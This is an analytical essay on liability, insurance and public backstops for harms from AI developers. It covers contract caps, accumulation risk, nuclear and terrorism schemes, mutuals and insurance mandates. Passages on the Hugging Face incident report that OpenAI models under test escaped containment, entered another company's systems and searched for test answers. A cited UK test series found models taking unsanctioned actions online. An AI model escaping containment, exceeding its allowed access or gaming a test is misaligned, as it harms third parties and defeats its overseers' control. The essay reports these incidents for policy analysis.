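Even if every claim succeeds, the developer pays 2% of the harm. The hospital or its insurer must pay the other $4.9 million. If the hospital's policy excludes AI and the hospital cannot pay, the patient bears part of the loss. CSIS describes the same shift of risk from developers to deployers and from deployers to consumers.

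These caps weaken insurers' influence over developers. The developer's insurer has $100,000 at stake in this accident, so it has little reason to ask how reliably the model handles medical appointments. The hospital's insurer has far more at stake, but it can inspect only the hospital and perhaps the startup.

The patient could also sue the developer directly. The cap would not limit her claim because she never agreed to it, but she would have to persuade a court that the developer is liable under negligence or product liability law. As courts decide when developers are liable, developers' insurers may have to give much more attention to accidents like this one.

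Copyright is the main exception to the caps, because of promises like Microsoft's to its Copilot customers. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no cap. An uncapped promise can shift the whole loss back to the developer and restore its reason to prevent that loss.

Buyers won this exception for copyright but mostly not for wrong answers, perhaps because copyright risk depends heavily on training data, which only the developer controls, while the harm from a wrong answer also depends on how the deployer uses it. If so, developers may agree to carry other risks that deployers cannot manage, such as a hidden fault that appears after a model update.

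### The Hugging Face incident

Trout's example of harm to third parties was a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was not a party to the tests, and no contract capped what OpenAI might owe it as a result. OpenAI's customers didn't have much influence over the risk either, because a bank that asks for a safety certificate is asking about a product it wants to buy rather than the developer's internal tests.

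A company that suffers a break-in normally pays the initial costs of finding out what the intruder reached, securing its systems and warning anyone affected. Unless OpenAI reimbursed it, Hugging Face bore these costs together with any cyber insurer it had.

To recover such costs in court, Hugging Face would probably have to show that OpenAI ran its tests carelessly. Even then it might fail, because American courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the careless party.

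Several kinds of insurance might apply to an incident like this:

- **The victim's cyber policy** would typically pay for investigation and recovery above the retention. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but it would have had no say in how the developer ran its tests.
- **The developer's cyber policy** might not respond, because the intrusion was not into the developer's own systems. Much would depend on the wording.
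- **The developer's technology errors and omissions policy** is a poor fit, because the developer was not supplying the victim with a product or service in that test.
- **The developer's general liability policy** would probably not pay for lost or exposed data, because insurers generally do not count data as physical property.

A policy that explicitly covered harm caused by models during testing would settle most of these doubts, but it might still pay nothing. If the victim's costs came to $2 million and the developer's retention (the amount it must pay before insurance applies) was $10 million, the developer would pay the whole claim and its insurer might never hear of it. An insurer that wanted to prevent a worse accident would therefore have to require the developer to report incidents that fall below the retention.

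An insurer would also have to set conditions on how developers test their models, such as keeping the tests off the public internet, monitoring them continuously and making sure that staff can stop them. To check those conditions, the insurer would need access to unreleased models and the systems that run them. A developer would be unlikely to grant that access in return for a policy it could do without.

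### Which developers could pay $20 billion

In Shavell's model, insurance makes a company more careful when its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. To test whether this applies to frontier developers, Trout looked for the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He found single policies in the low billions of dollars for airlines and nuclear operators. Some companies reach the low tens of billions by combining policies. He settled on $20 billion as a rough ceiling and asked which developers could pay that much themselves.

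Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly absorb a large liability. In 2025 each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout expected such a liability to bankrupt most startups, including Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of about $2 billion. He thought Anthropic was the most likely of them to raise more money, however. He was unsure about OpenAI, which had revenue of $3.7 billion and an estimated loss of $5 billion in 2024. Its investors might have paid to rescue it or tried to sell.

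He also considered xAI less likely than other startups to be judgment-proof, partly because of Elon Musk's fortune. This is a weak reason because shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. Musk's money would help victims only if he chose to put more of it into the company.

Anthropic's financial position has changed greatly since then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis by an AI commentator, puts its money on hand at $131 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. EconoTimes reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz explains that a rise in Anthropic's share value forced it to revalue some notes on its books, and says its cash flow in that period was positive.

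| Amount | Size | Share of Anthropic's money on hand |
|---|---|---|
| Highest limit CSIS found on specialist AI cover | $50 million | 0.04% |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 1.1% |
| Trout's ceiling for commercial cover | $20 billion | 15% |

Anthropic could therefore pay a $20 billion claim today, but it has promised to spend far more than it holds. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company expects to meet them from future revenue and fundraising. An accident that frightened away both customers and investors could leave it unable to pay, and its victims would then have to compete with suppliers for what remained.

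The large developers could probably pay for any accident that private insurers could cover, as long as the accident did not also destroy their business. Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the main problem with their incentives. He says this surprised him, because he and Weil had both argued the opposite. His conclusion is more credible because he works for an AI insurer and it removes the simplest argument for selling these companies insurance.

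### Whether a premium would change a decision

Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, risk-based pricing is also unlikely to change their behavior, because the discount would be worth a small fraction of $20 billion.

A hypothetical example shows how much a premium could influence a developer. A developer buys $20 billion of cover. The insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of an accident that uses the whole limit, and charges $400 million a year. More testing before each release would halve the risk and the premium, saving the developer $200 million a year. But each day of delay to a new model costs the developer $10 million in lost profit, so 20 days of delay a year would cancel out the saving.

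The discount would pay for 20 days of delay in a year, but not for a three-month pause, which would cost about $900 million. It could also pay for a great deal of security and monitoring that causes no delay. If the developer expected the model to earn billions, the premium would hardly affect its decision about whether to train the model.

The effect almost disappears for a policy the size of OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million. At the same rate, the premium would be $6 million, and halving the risk would save $3 million, enough to pay for about seven hours of delay.

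Insurance adds even less than the 20-day figure implies, because a developer that can afford a $20 billion loss already has the same $200 million incentive to test its models without insurance. The premium changes its decision only if its managers underestimate the risk, and such managers may not want a policy that looks overpriced to them.

An insurer could have a larger effect by refusing cover, but only if the developer could not operate without it. No frontier developer today needs insurance against catastrophes to operate.

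### What else insurers might correct

Trout examines several causes, other than the money at stake, that could explain why rich developers take too little care. Trout believes insurers could help with four of them if they covered most of the industry.

Developers competing for market share work hard to reduce false answers, because customers notice them, but preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. As evidence that developers neglect this risk, Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. These are signs of a problem, but they do not measure how far the companies underspend on safety.

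Anthropic's filing gives more direct evidence of competitive pressure. EconoTimes reports that the company may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and warns investors that this could harm its competitive position. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. A discount on insurance would not outweigh that fear. An insurer might ease it by requiring the same tests of every developer it covered, but a developer it didn't cover could still gain by skipping them.

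Suppose a safety research project costs $100 million, and five developers could each copy the results and reduce their expected claims by $30 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five could save $150 million. Trout expects such an insurer to support research on controlling untrustworthy agents and testing for dangerous capabilities, but not on entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' current products. The insurer would save only on losses within its policies, so at today's limits it would have little reason to fund either kind of research.

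One company's accident can harm the others in its industry, as American nuclear operators found after Three Mile Island. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging details began to emerge, other operators pressed the two to settle. INPO, the operators' inspection body, later helped force out the chief executive of one plant owner by passing information to the federal regulator.

Trout adds that well-meaning developers can also fail as a group. If five developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them releases such a model. Sharing information and test results could lower that risk.

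An ordinary liability insurer is poorly suited to this problem because it pays an accident's victims, not the competitors who lose business. A mutual owned by the developers would have a better reason to act, since its owners would suffer those losses. The nuclear record supports this only in part. Operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and since 1975 they had also had to share the cost of a very large accident at any plant. They still did not create INPO or their mutual until after Three Mile Island, when they also faced the threat of tougher regulation.

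The company that builds a powerful system fastest may be the one that most underestimates its dangers. Trout thinks insurers could correct this. But the leaders of these companies already talk about extreme risks. Trout himself cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. An underwriter who warned Amodei about such risks would tell him nothing new, and the risks are too large for a premium to reflect.

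Insurers could be more useful where founders accept the general danger but overestimate their own company's precautions. For example, a developer may believe its test systems are secure, while an inspector who has seen several rivals' systems knows they are not. Trout expects overconfident founders to buy less insurance than they should, so he thinks governments would probably have to require it.

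## Losses too large or too widely shared for private insurers

Trout's rough ceiling of $20 billion applies to one company's cover. An insurer could lose as much on thousands of small policies if the same fault triggered all of them, which is known as accumulation risk. CSIS considers this an important reason even the largest AI developers can buy only a few hundred million dollars of cover.

### Why selling more policies may not help

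Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies to companies that use AI agents, and each company has a 1% chance of a $10 million loss each year. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $1 billion. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $100 million, so the insurer pays between $900 million and $1.1 billion in about two years out of three.

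Now suppose all the agents run on one model, and the losses happen only if this model fails. The expected total is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let *σ²* be the variance of the loss on one policy, *n* the number of policies, and *ρ* the correlation between the losses on any two of them. The variance of the total is *nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²*, where the second part comes from losses that tend to happen together. Dividing by *n²* gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

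*σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]*

As the insurer sells more policies, *1/n* shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches *σ²ρ*. If *ρ* is above zero, selling more policies cannot reduce the variance below *σ²ρ*. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss in the example, where the expected loss is $100,000 per policy.

| Number of policies | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
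| 100 | $99,500 | $140,000 |
| 10,000 | $9,950 | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $995 | $99,500 |

In this example, a correlation as small as 0.01 could come from a fault that hits all customers simultaneously once in 10,000 years, while all other losses stay independent.

Correlation also makes cover expensive. Suppose the insurer must be able to survive all but the worst year in 200, as European rules require, and its investors want 10% a year on their capital. With independent losses, it needs about $270 million in capital beyond its expected claims, and paying investors their return adds $2,700 to each premium. If one model failure triggers every policy, it needs about $99 billion, which adds $990,000. Few customers would pay over $1 million to cover an expected loss of $100,000.

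### How AI losses could happen together

The coalition behind *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, lists several causes that many AI users share:

- Three developers supply more than 80% of the market for the models underneath AI products. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the update a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions.
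- Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud services that agents run on.
- Many companies use the same applications. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce.
- One court ruling can expand liability for thousands of customers on the same day. The coalition partly blames unexpected legal changes for the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s.
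- Agents that deal with one another may amplify each other's mistakes, as trading programs do in a flash crash.

The company leading the coalition sells AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The coalition knows of no catastrophic loss from agents' interactions so far. It notes that most companies building on these models keep a backup model from another developer, which protects them against an outage but not against a wrong answer that nobody notices.

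The market shares don't show how many customers would suffer a loss. Suppose a third of the 10,000 companies use the same model, and a fault in it harms one in ten of them. The insurer then faces about 333 claims totalling $3.3 billion, which would make for a very bad year but is far less than $100 billion. To estimate such losses, insurers need to know which customers use which model and for what, and the coalition says nobody tracks this systematically. Commercial modellers have begun to develop scenarios. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the modelling company CyberCube, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum sort possible AI catastrophes into six families.

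CSIS overstates how much worse accumulation is for AI than for cyber insurance. It argues that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to every other company with the same software. But the NotPetya malware spread across companies worldwide, and CSIS itself compares a model failure to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty software update disabled computers at thousands of organisations. Cyber insurers have faced accumulation risk for years, so it does not make AI uninsurable, though it does limit how much cover they can sell.

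For now, insurers limit their exposure by capping coverage in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding failures at the companies that supply the models. This exclusion is hard to enforce without good records, because the insurer would have to work out whether the model or the customer's own software caused the error, perhaps by running the same prompts on the model alone. Where the exclusion applies, the customer may be unable to recover the loss elsewhere, because the developer's contract commonly caps its liability at a year's fees.

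### How much private insurers can pay

In 2023, American property and casualty insurers' assets exceeded what they expected to owe by about $1.1 trillion. A $100 billion loss would equal about 9% of this surplus. But the surplus also has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and every other risk these companies insure. It is also divided among many companies, and the loss would fall on the ones that sold the AI policies.

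The coalition expects losses in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. It considers a catastrophe above roughly $50 billion nearly uninsurable. These figures are rough guides, since much depends on how many insurers share the loss and how quickly they have to pay.

An AI disaster could also hurt insurers' investments. The coalition cites an estimate that AI companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns between ChatGPT's launch and late 2025. If an accident destroyed confidence in those companies, insurers would owe more just as their assets lost value, which rarely happens after a hurricane.

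### The nuclear scheme

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover all the harm a nuclear accident might cause. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. Payment for an accident at a power plant now works in three stages:

1. The plant's own liability insurance pays up to $500 million.
2. If the harm is greater, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the cost, up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion. (The coalition gives the older figure of $13 billion.)
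3. If that is not enough, Congress reviews the accident and decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

The law caps what the operators owe but sets no amount for the third stage, which the coalition describes as the government's layer of cover.

| Harm from the accident | Plant's insurer pays | All operators pay | Left to Congress or victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
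| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion ($47 million per reactor) | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | About $15 billion | About $84.5 billion |

Each stage affects safety differently. The insurer inspects the plant and adjusts the premium, which rewards care. The shared payments give operators a reason to worry about one another's plants, but operators owe the same amount however well they run their own. The cap subsidises risk, because operators owe nothing for harm above it.

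The scheme's modest net revenue for the government, which the coalition points out, doesn't prove that operators paid a fair price. If an accident that left $84.5 billion unpaid had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, a fair fee would be $84.5 million a year. A government that charged a tenth of that would still show a profit as long as no such accident happened.

### The terrorism schemes

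After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, so planes stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped. Congress responded by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002.

Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, the government shares the cost if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the lines the scheme covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest, and total payments stop at $100 billion a year. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in these premiums and suffers $700 million of losses. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the government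 pays the other $400 million.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the government can later recover some of its spending through a surcharge on policyholders. The coalition therefore calls the scheme a straight subsidy. The subsidy does limited damage to safety because the owner of an office tower can do little to stop a terrorist plot. An AI developer has much more control over whether its model causes a disaster, so free cover for developers would be more dangerous.

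The United Kingdom charges insurers for its terrorism scheme. Reinsurers withdrew from the British terrorism market after IRA bombs hit the City of London in 1992 and 1993, and the government helped insurers set up a mutual called Pool Re. Insurers keep part of each loss and pay Pool Re premiums to cover the rest. If the fund built up from these premiums runs out, the Treasury lends Pool Re money, which Pool Re repays from later premiums. Charging premiums lets a scheme offer discounts for well-protected buildings, which a free scheme cannot do.

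The Geneva Association (2026) reviewed schemes like these and argues that governments should not treat them as substitutes for prevention, and that well-designed schemes can strengthen the incentive to reduce risk. Its members would benefit from government support, but the difference between the American and British schemes supports its point about design.

Both countries' schemes already cover some digital attacks. Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018, and the American scheme applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism. Neither covers an accident in which a model gives thousands of companies the same wrong answer.

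### A public backstop for AI

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for AI, a public promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. It attributes to the coalition a plan in which private companies would pay roughly the first $500 million of a loss and an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions. The coalition's proposal is less specific. Its $500 million is the first layer of the nuclear scheme, "low tens of billions" is its estimate of the losses that would strain private insurers, and it labels the proportions in its AI diagram as illustrative. The coalition also says that being listed as a co-author does not mean endorsing every claim, which makes the list weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

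The coalition does agree with CSIS that private insurers and the industry should pay first, and that the government should pay only the excess. In return, the government could demand premiums, security measures and disclosure. Private insurers cannot run classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, so the government could also share summary scores from those tests.

The best argument for an explicit government backstop is that companies already expect the government to rescue them after a disaster, and pay nothing for that help. With a backstop, the government could charge them in advance. But a politician who wants faster adoption of AI may set the charge too low, and developers would lobby for that.

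The promise of a backstop may lead developers to take more risks. If it does, CSIS is wrong to argue that the backstop would never pay, and so would cost nothing, if private insurers can cope by themselves. CSIS recognises this danger elsewhere, when it warns against copying the terrorism scheme's subsidy.

Congress would also have to define the event that triggers payment. CSIS recommends specifying in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be, and who certifies them, to avoid years of litigation like Merck's. It notes that this was easier for nuclear power because reactors are at known sites, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries.

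This objection is strong for faults that spread through many customers' products but much weaker for a single disaster at a developer, such as the theft of a dangerous model. Frontier developers, like nuclear operators, are few, and investigators could probably establish whose model it was. The nuclear scheme therefore suits disasters that start with one developer, while scattered losses from a shared model seem to fit the terrorism scheme better, in which the government reinsures many insurers at once.

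### Making developers pay for one another

The coalition's main proposal for the industry's own share is a mutual, through which frontier developers would insure each other. They would pay premiums in advance, and the mutual could use some of the money for inspections and safety research. It could also encourage prevention by charging careless members more.

But a mutual with five members would spread risk poorly. If each contributed $4 billion, one accident could use up the whole $20 billion fund. The members would then have to refill it, perhaps while investors were pulling out of the entire industry.

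Shared residual liability, which Weil supports, would collect money after an accident. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe, each frontier developer would owe a share of the damages. In the coalition's version, the others would pay only what the responsible developer could not.

Suppose an accident causes $60 billion of harm and the responsible developer can pay $20 billion before it fails. Its four competitors would split the remaining $40 billion, owing $10 billion each. If each competitor puts the chance of this accident at 1% a year, it expects to lose $100 million a year from the developer's carelessness. It would therefore gain by sharing a security tool with the developer or pressing it to delay a dangerous test.

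Shared liability hardly changes a careless developer's incentives, because the developer still cannot lose more than it has. Its competitors would also need some way to influence it. Nuclear operators can inspect one another's plants, but AI developers guard their unreleased models from competitors. Without inspection rights, shared liability would mostly compensate victims rather than prevent harm, which is still useful and costs taxpayers nothing unless the competitors fail too.

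Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) borrows a different feature of the nuclear scheme. Developers would be liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. As in the nuclear scheme, someone else would bear the harm above the limit. The developer's liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue the cloud provider or other suppliers. Exclusive liability reduces accumulation, because one accident leads to claims under one company's policies rather than those of everyone in the supply chain. But it removes a reason for suppliers to take care, unless the developer can recover money from them.

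### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also pass risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which reinsurers already use for natural disasters and cyberattacks. Investors put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. They get the money back unless a disaster defined in the contract happens, in which case some or all of it goes towards the losses.

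For example, a developer could issue $500 million of bonds whose investors lose their principal if its model causes more than $5 billion of damage. Investors who put the yearly risk at 2% would expect to lose $10 million a year, so they might ask for $30 million a year in extra interest. If the developer's security then deteriorated and investors noticed, they would demand more interest on the next bond. The developer pays investors in advance to bear $500 million of the losses from an accident, without any public subsidy.

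The bonds reward prevention only if investors can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. The coalition doubts that investors can do this without the same expensive tests that an insurer needs. The bonds are also costly because they tie up the full amount in advance. They provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

Investors have another reason to be wary of bonds against AI catastrophes, which is that a catastrophe could wipe out the bond and much of the stock market in the same week. Hurricane bonds appeal to them partly because a hurricane seldom lowers the price of their shares.

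### Charging for a risk that no one can insure

Some harms are too large for any of these arrangements. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about 15 times the surplus of the country's property and casualty insurers. A worse catastrophe might leave no working courts to award damages, or nobody to receive them.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for risks that private insurers can't cover. The fee would depend on how much risk experts think each developer poses. If they estimated that a developer had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would pay $1 billion a year. A precaution that halved the chance would cut the fee by $500 million. The government would spend the fees on safety research. The fee could make developers more careful even if the government could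 never compensate the victims, so it works more like a tax than insurance.

This approach depends on the estimates, which cannot be checked against a record of past catastrophes because no such record exists. Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It asks each expert for an estimate and a prediction of how the others will answer, and it pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly. But honest experts can share the same mistake, and Trout's panel would include the developers, who save money if the group's estimate is low.

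### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would have courts award punitive damages when a developer carelessly causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous. The developer would pay for the risk it took as well as compensating for the actual harm.

Suppose one in every 1,000 incidents of a certain kind turns into a $1 trillion catastrophe. Courts could never collect that sum, but they could charge developers $1 billion for each of the other 999 incidents, the near misses. Developers would then face roughly the right expected cost before any catastrophe happened. If one incident in ten became a catastrophe, the charge for each near miss would have to be about $100 billion, which few developers could pay. This method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

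Some near misses may already be common. CSIS cites a test series reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. But nobody knows whether one in a thousand such incidents could become a catastrophe or one in a billion, and the damages depend directly on that rate.

American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a break-in caused $2 million of harm, punitive damages would usually have to stay below $20 million, far less than $1 billion. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the plan needs compulsory reporting.

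### Whether ordinary precautions prevent catastrophes

Weil's best evidence that the same precautions reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses is the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to CSIS, OpenAI had switched off the models' safety guardrails to test their hacking ability. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the internet and searched for the test's answers. Better containment would have prevented this small loss, and it would also help if a far more dangerous model tried to escape.

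Containment would not have prevented most of the known losses, such as those from Air Canada's chatbot misleading a customer, the fraud against Arup and Anthropic's copyright dispute. An insurer that pays for such losses has reason to ask about training data and false answers, which have little to do with a model escaping.

Suppose a developer's insurer expects $100 million of claims a year: $70 million for copyright, $20 million for wrong answers and $10 million for break-ins by the developer's models. The developer can spend $15 million a year on either of two precautions:

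| Precaution | Effect | Fall in premium | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright checks | Halve copyright claims | $35 million | Yes |
| Better containment | Halves break-ins | $5 million | No |

If containment also halved a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would be worth another $500 million a year to society. The premium reflects none of that benefit, so the developer buys the copyright checks and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. The insurer has no financial reason to insist on containment either, because containment would save it only $5 million in claims.

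Weil is therefore right that some precautions serve both purposes, but the discount for them may be too small to matter. The discount would grow if break-ins became more expensive. If expected break-in claims were $40 million, containment would save $20 million and pay for itself. Such an increase is possible, since CSIS describes these incidents as roughly monthly by the summer of 2026.

Even then, the developer would stop improving its containment once further improvements cost more than they saved in ordinary claims. That level of containment might hold today's models but fail against a more capable one that searches harder for flaws. A policy that covered only escapes, stolen models and attacks by agents would increase the overlap, because claims over copyright and wrong answers would no longer dominate the premium.

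## Laws that would require AI developers to carry insurance

Few frontier developers would choose to buy a policy that covered only escapes, stolen models and attacks by agents. A poorer developer would be paying mostly to cover losses that it could never have paid for itself, as in Shavell's model. A richer developer can pay for most accidents itself, and an insurer unsure of the risk would charge it a high premium. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost 6–10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 10%, a developer pays as if it expected to use up the whole limit once a decade, which few founders believe their own company will do.

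Competition makes developers even less likely to buy insurance voluntarily. A developer that accepts an insurer's inspections may fall weeks behind rivals that don't, so each would rather the others went first. A legal requirement would apply to all of them at once. It would also give insurers more reason to invest in safety, because a customer that became safer with an insurer's help couldn't then decide to go without a policy.

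Compulsory insurance still depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to a panel that had suggested encouraging insurance. If a law shields developers from most lawsuits, their premiums will be low no matter how dangerous their models are.

### Three possible mandates

Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate and expects a broad one to achieve little. Weil would instead require developers to carry a minimum level of insurance for harms that private insurers can afford to cover. Insurers would also do the safety checks that some American bills assign to licensed auditors.

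| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate | Minimum cover for insurable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Harms | Many kinds, mostly small, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes that insurers may not exclude | Harms that private insurers can pay for |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more | A minimum that the government sets for different circumstances |
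| Eligible insurers | Almost any, including captives | Financially strong insurers, but no captives | Insurers that meet solvency and conduct rules |
| Likely market | Several competing insurers | One specialised insurer | Competing insurers |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers of unusual risks to compete for customers. They would exclude AI from ordinary policies, sell AI cover separately, and learn what to charge from claims as they came in. Companies would at least know what their policies covered. But insurers would spread their attention over many customers and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. An industry insider told Trout that even if the law forbade this exclusion, an insurer might at best form a working group on catastrophes.

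The narrow mandate has the opposite problem. Hardly any insurer would want to sell the required policy. Trout expects the supply of cover to fail somewhere above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they did not. Such an association is a pool through which the government can make insurers jointly cover a risk that none of them wants.

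A mutual should be cheaper because it returns any surplus to its members. It could also borrow engineers from the developers, who employ most of the people who understand the risks. Trout expects an association to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents, but still do more to prevent them than ordinary insurers would.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) also argues for a mutual, which would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. The article objects that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual could investigate, but its members would have to show their competitors what had failed. Dattani wrote the article with two colleagues from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could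 benefit from a larger market for it.

Weil, by contrast, relies on competition, arguing that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims and one that charges too much will lose customers. This works for losses that happen fairly often. But if a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, an insurer that charges far too little has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim, and can take its rivals' customers in the meantime. The single insurer in Trout's plan has no rivals to undercut it, so that plan is better suited to rare catastrophes and Weil's to more frequent harms.

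*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes requiring frontier developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would cover smaller, recurring losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme ones. Trout would instead use an industry pool for catastrophes, which seems better because ordinary insurers already handle small, frequent losses well.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has long warned about catastrophic risks, has called for AI developers to be required to carry insurance, as nuclear operators are. According to Reddy, a blogger, American nuclear operators had to buy as much private insurance as was available, and insurers formed a pool to provide it. The same rule for AI developers might change little at first, because OpenAI reportedly already has about as much cover as developers can buy. The law would also have to say what the insurance must cover,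 or developers could comply with policies that exclude the worst accidents.

AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could license only developers that are covered by a minimum amount of catastrophe bonds. This would do more to guarantee compensation than to improve safety, since bond investors do not normally inspect the developer.

### Which developers and which harms

A law requiring insurance must define which developers it covers. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The bill concerns liability rather than insurance, but an insurance mandate could use the same definitions. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a general model capable of catastrophic harm. Regulators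 can check the amount of computing fairly easily. As training methods improve, however, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with less computing and avoid the law.

The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers would be liable without proof of fault. An insurer that covered only such harm might go decades without a claim, so it would have to learn from smaller incidents, such as the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

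Under Trout's narrow mandate, insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or large-scale failures caused by the widespread use of AI agents. Trout also suggests requiring insurers to search regularly for new threats. He found that insurers tend to price catastrophes reasonably well once they know they are covering them, but that a kind of disaster they had not considered can ruin them.

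### How much cover, and from whom

Even with $2 billion in coverage, developers would be unable to pay all the damages from a large catastrophe. The coverage matters mainly because it gives the insurer a reason to hire experts.

In an invented example, one insurer covers five developers, each with a 2% chance each year of an accident that uses up its whole coverage limit. A team of inspectors would cost $20 million a year and cut that chance by a quarter.

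| Limit per developer | Expected claims from all five | Yearly saving from inspections | Worth hiring the team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $2.5 million | No |
| $2 billion | $200 million | $50 million | Yes |

The law also has to set a retention, the initial amount of any loss that the developer must bear itself. Weil wants developers to share the cost of losses so that they stay careful. The law could require a rich developer to pay the first $500 million, but a startup might not have the money, and its victims would then go unpaid for losses below that amount. Lawmakers could instead make the insurer pay victims from the first dollar and then collect the retention from the developer, but the insurer would have to check that the developer could repay it.

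Trout would accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best. Otherwise, a weak insurer could win customers with low prices and go bankrupt after the first disaster. A captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures, puts no outside pressure on its owner. It also has less reason to maintain a high rating, since it does not have to attract other customers. If the richest developers used captives, the smaller ones would have nobody to share an insurance pool with.

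An insurer pays nothing for harm above a policy's limit, so Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

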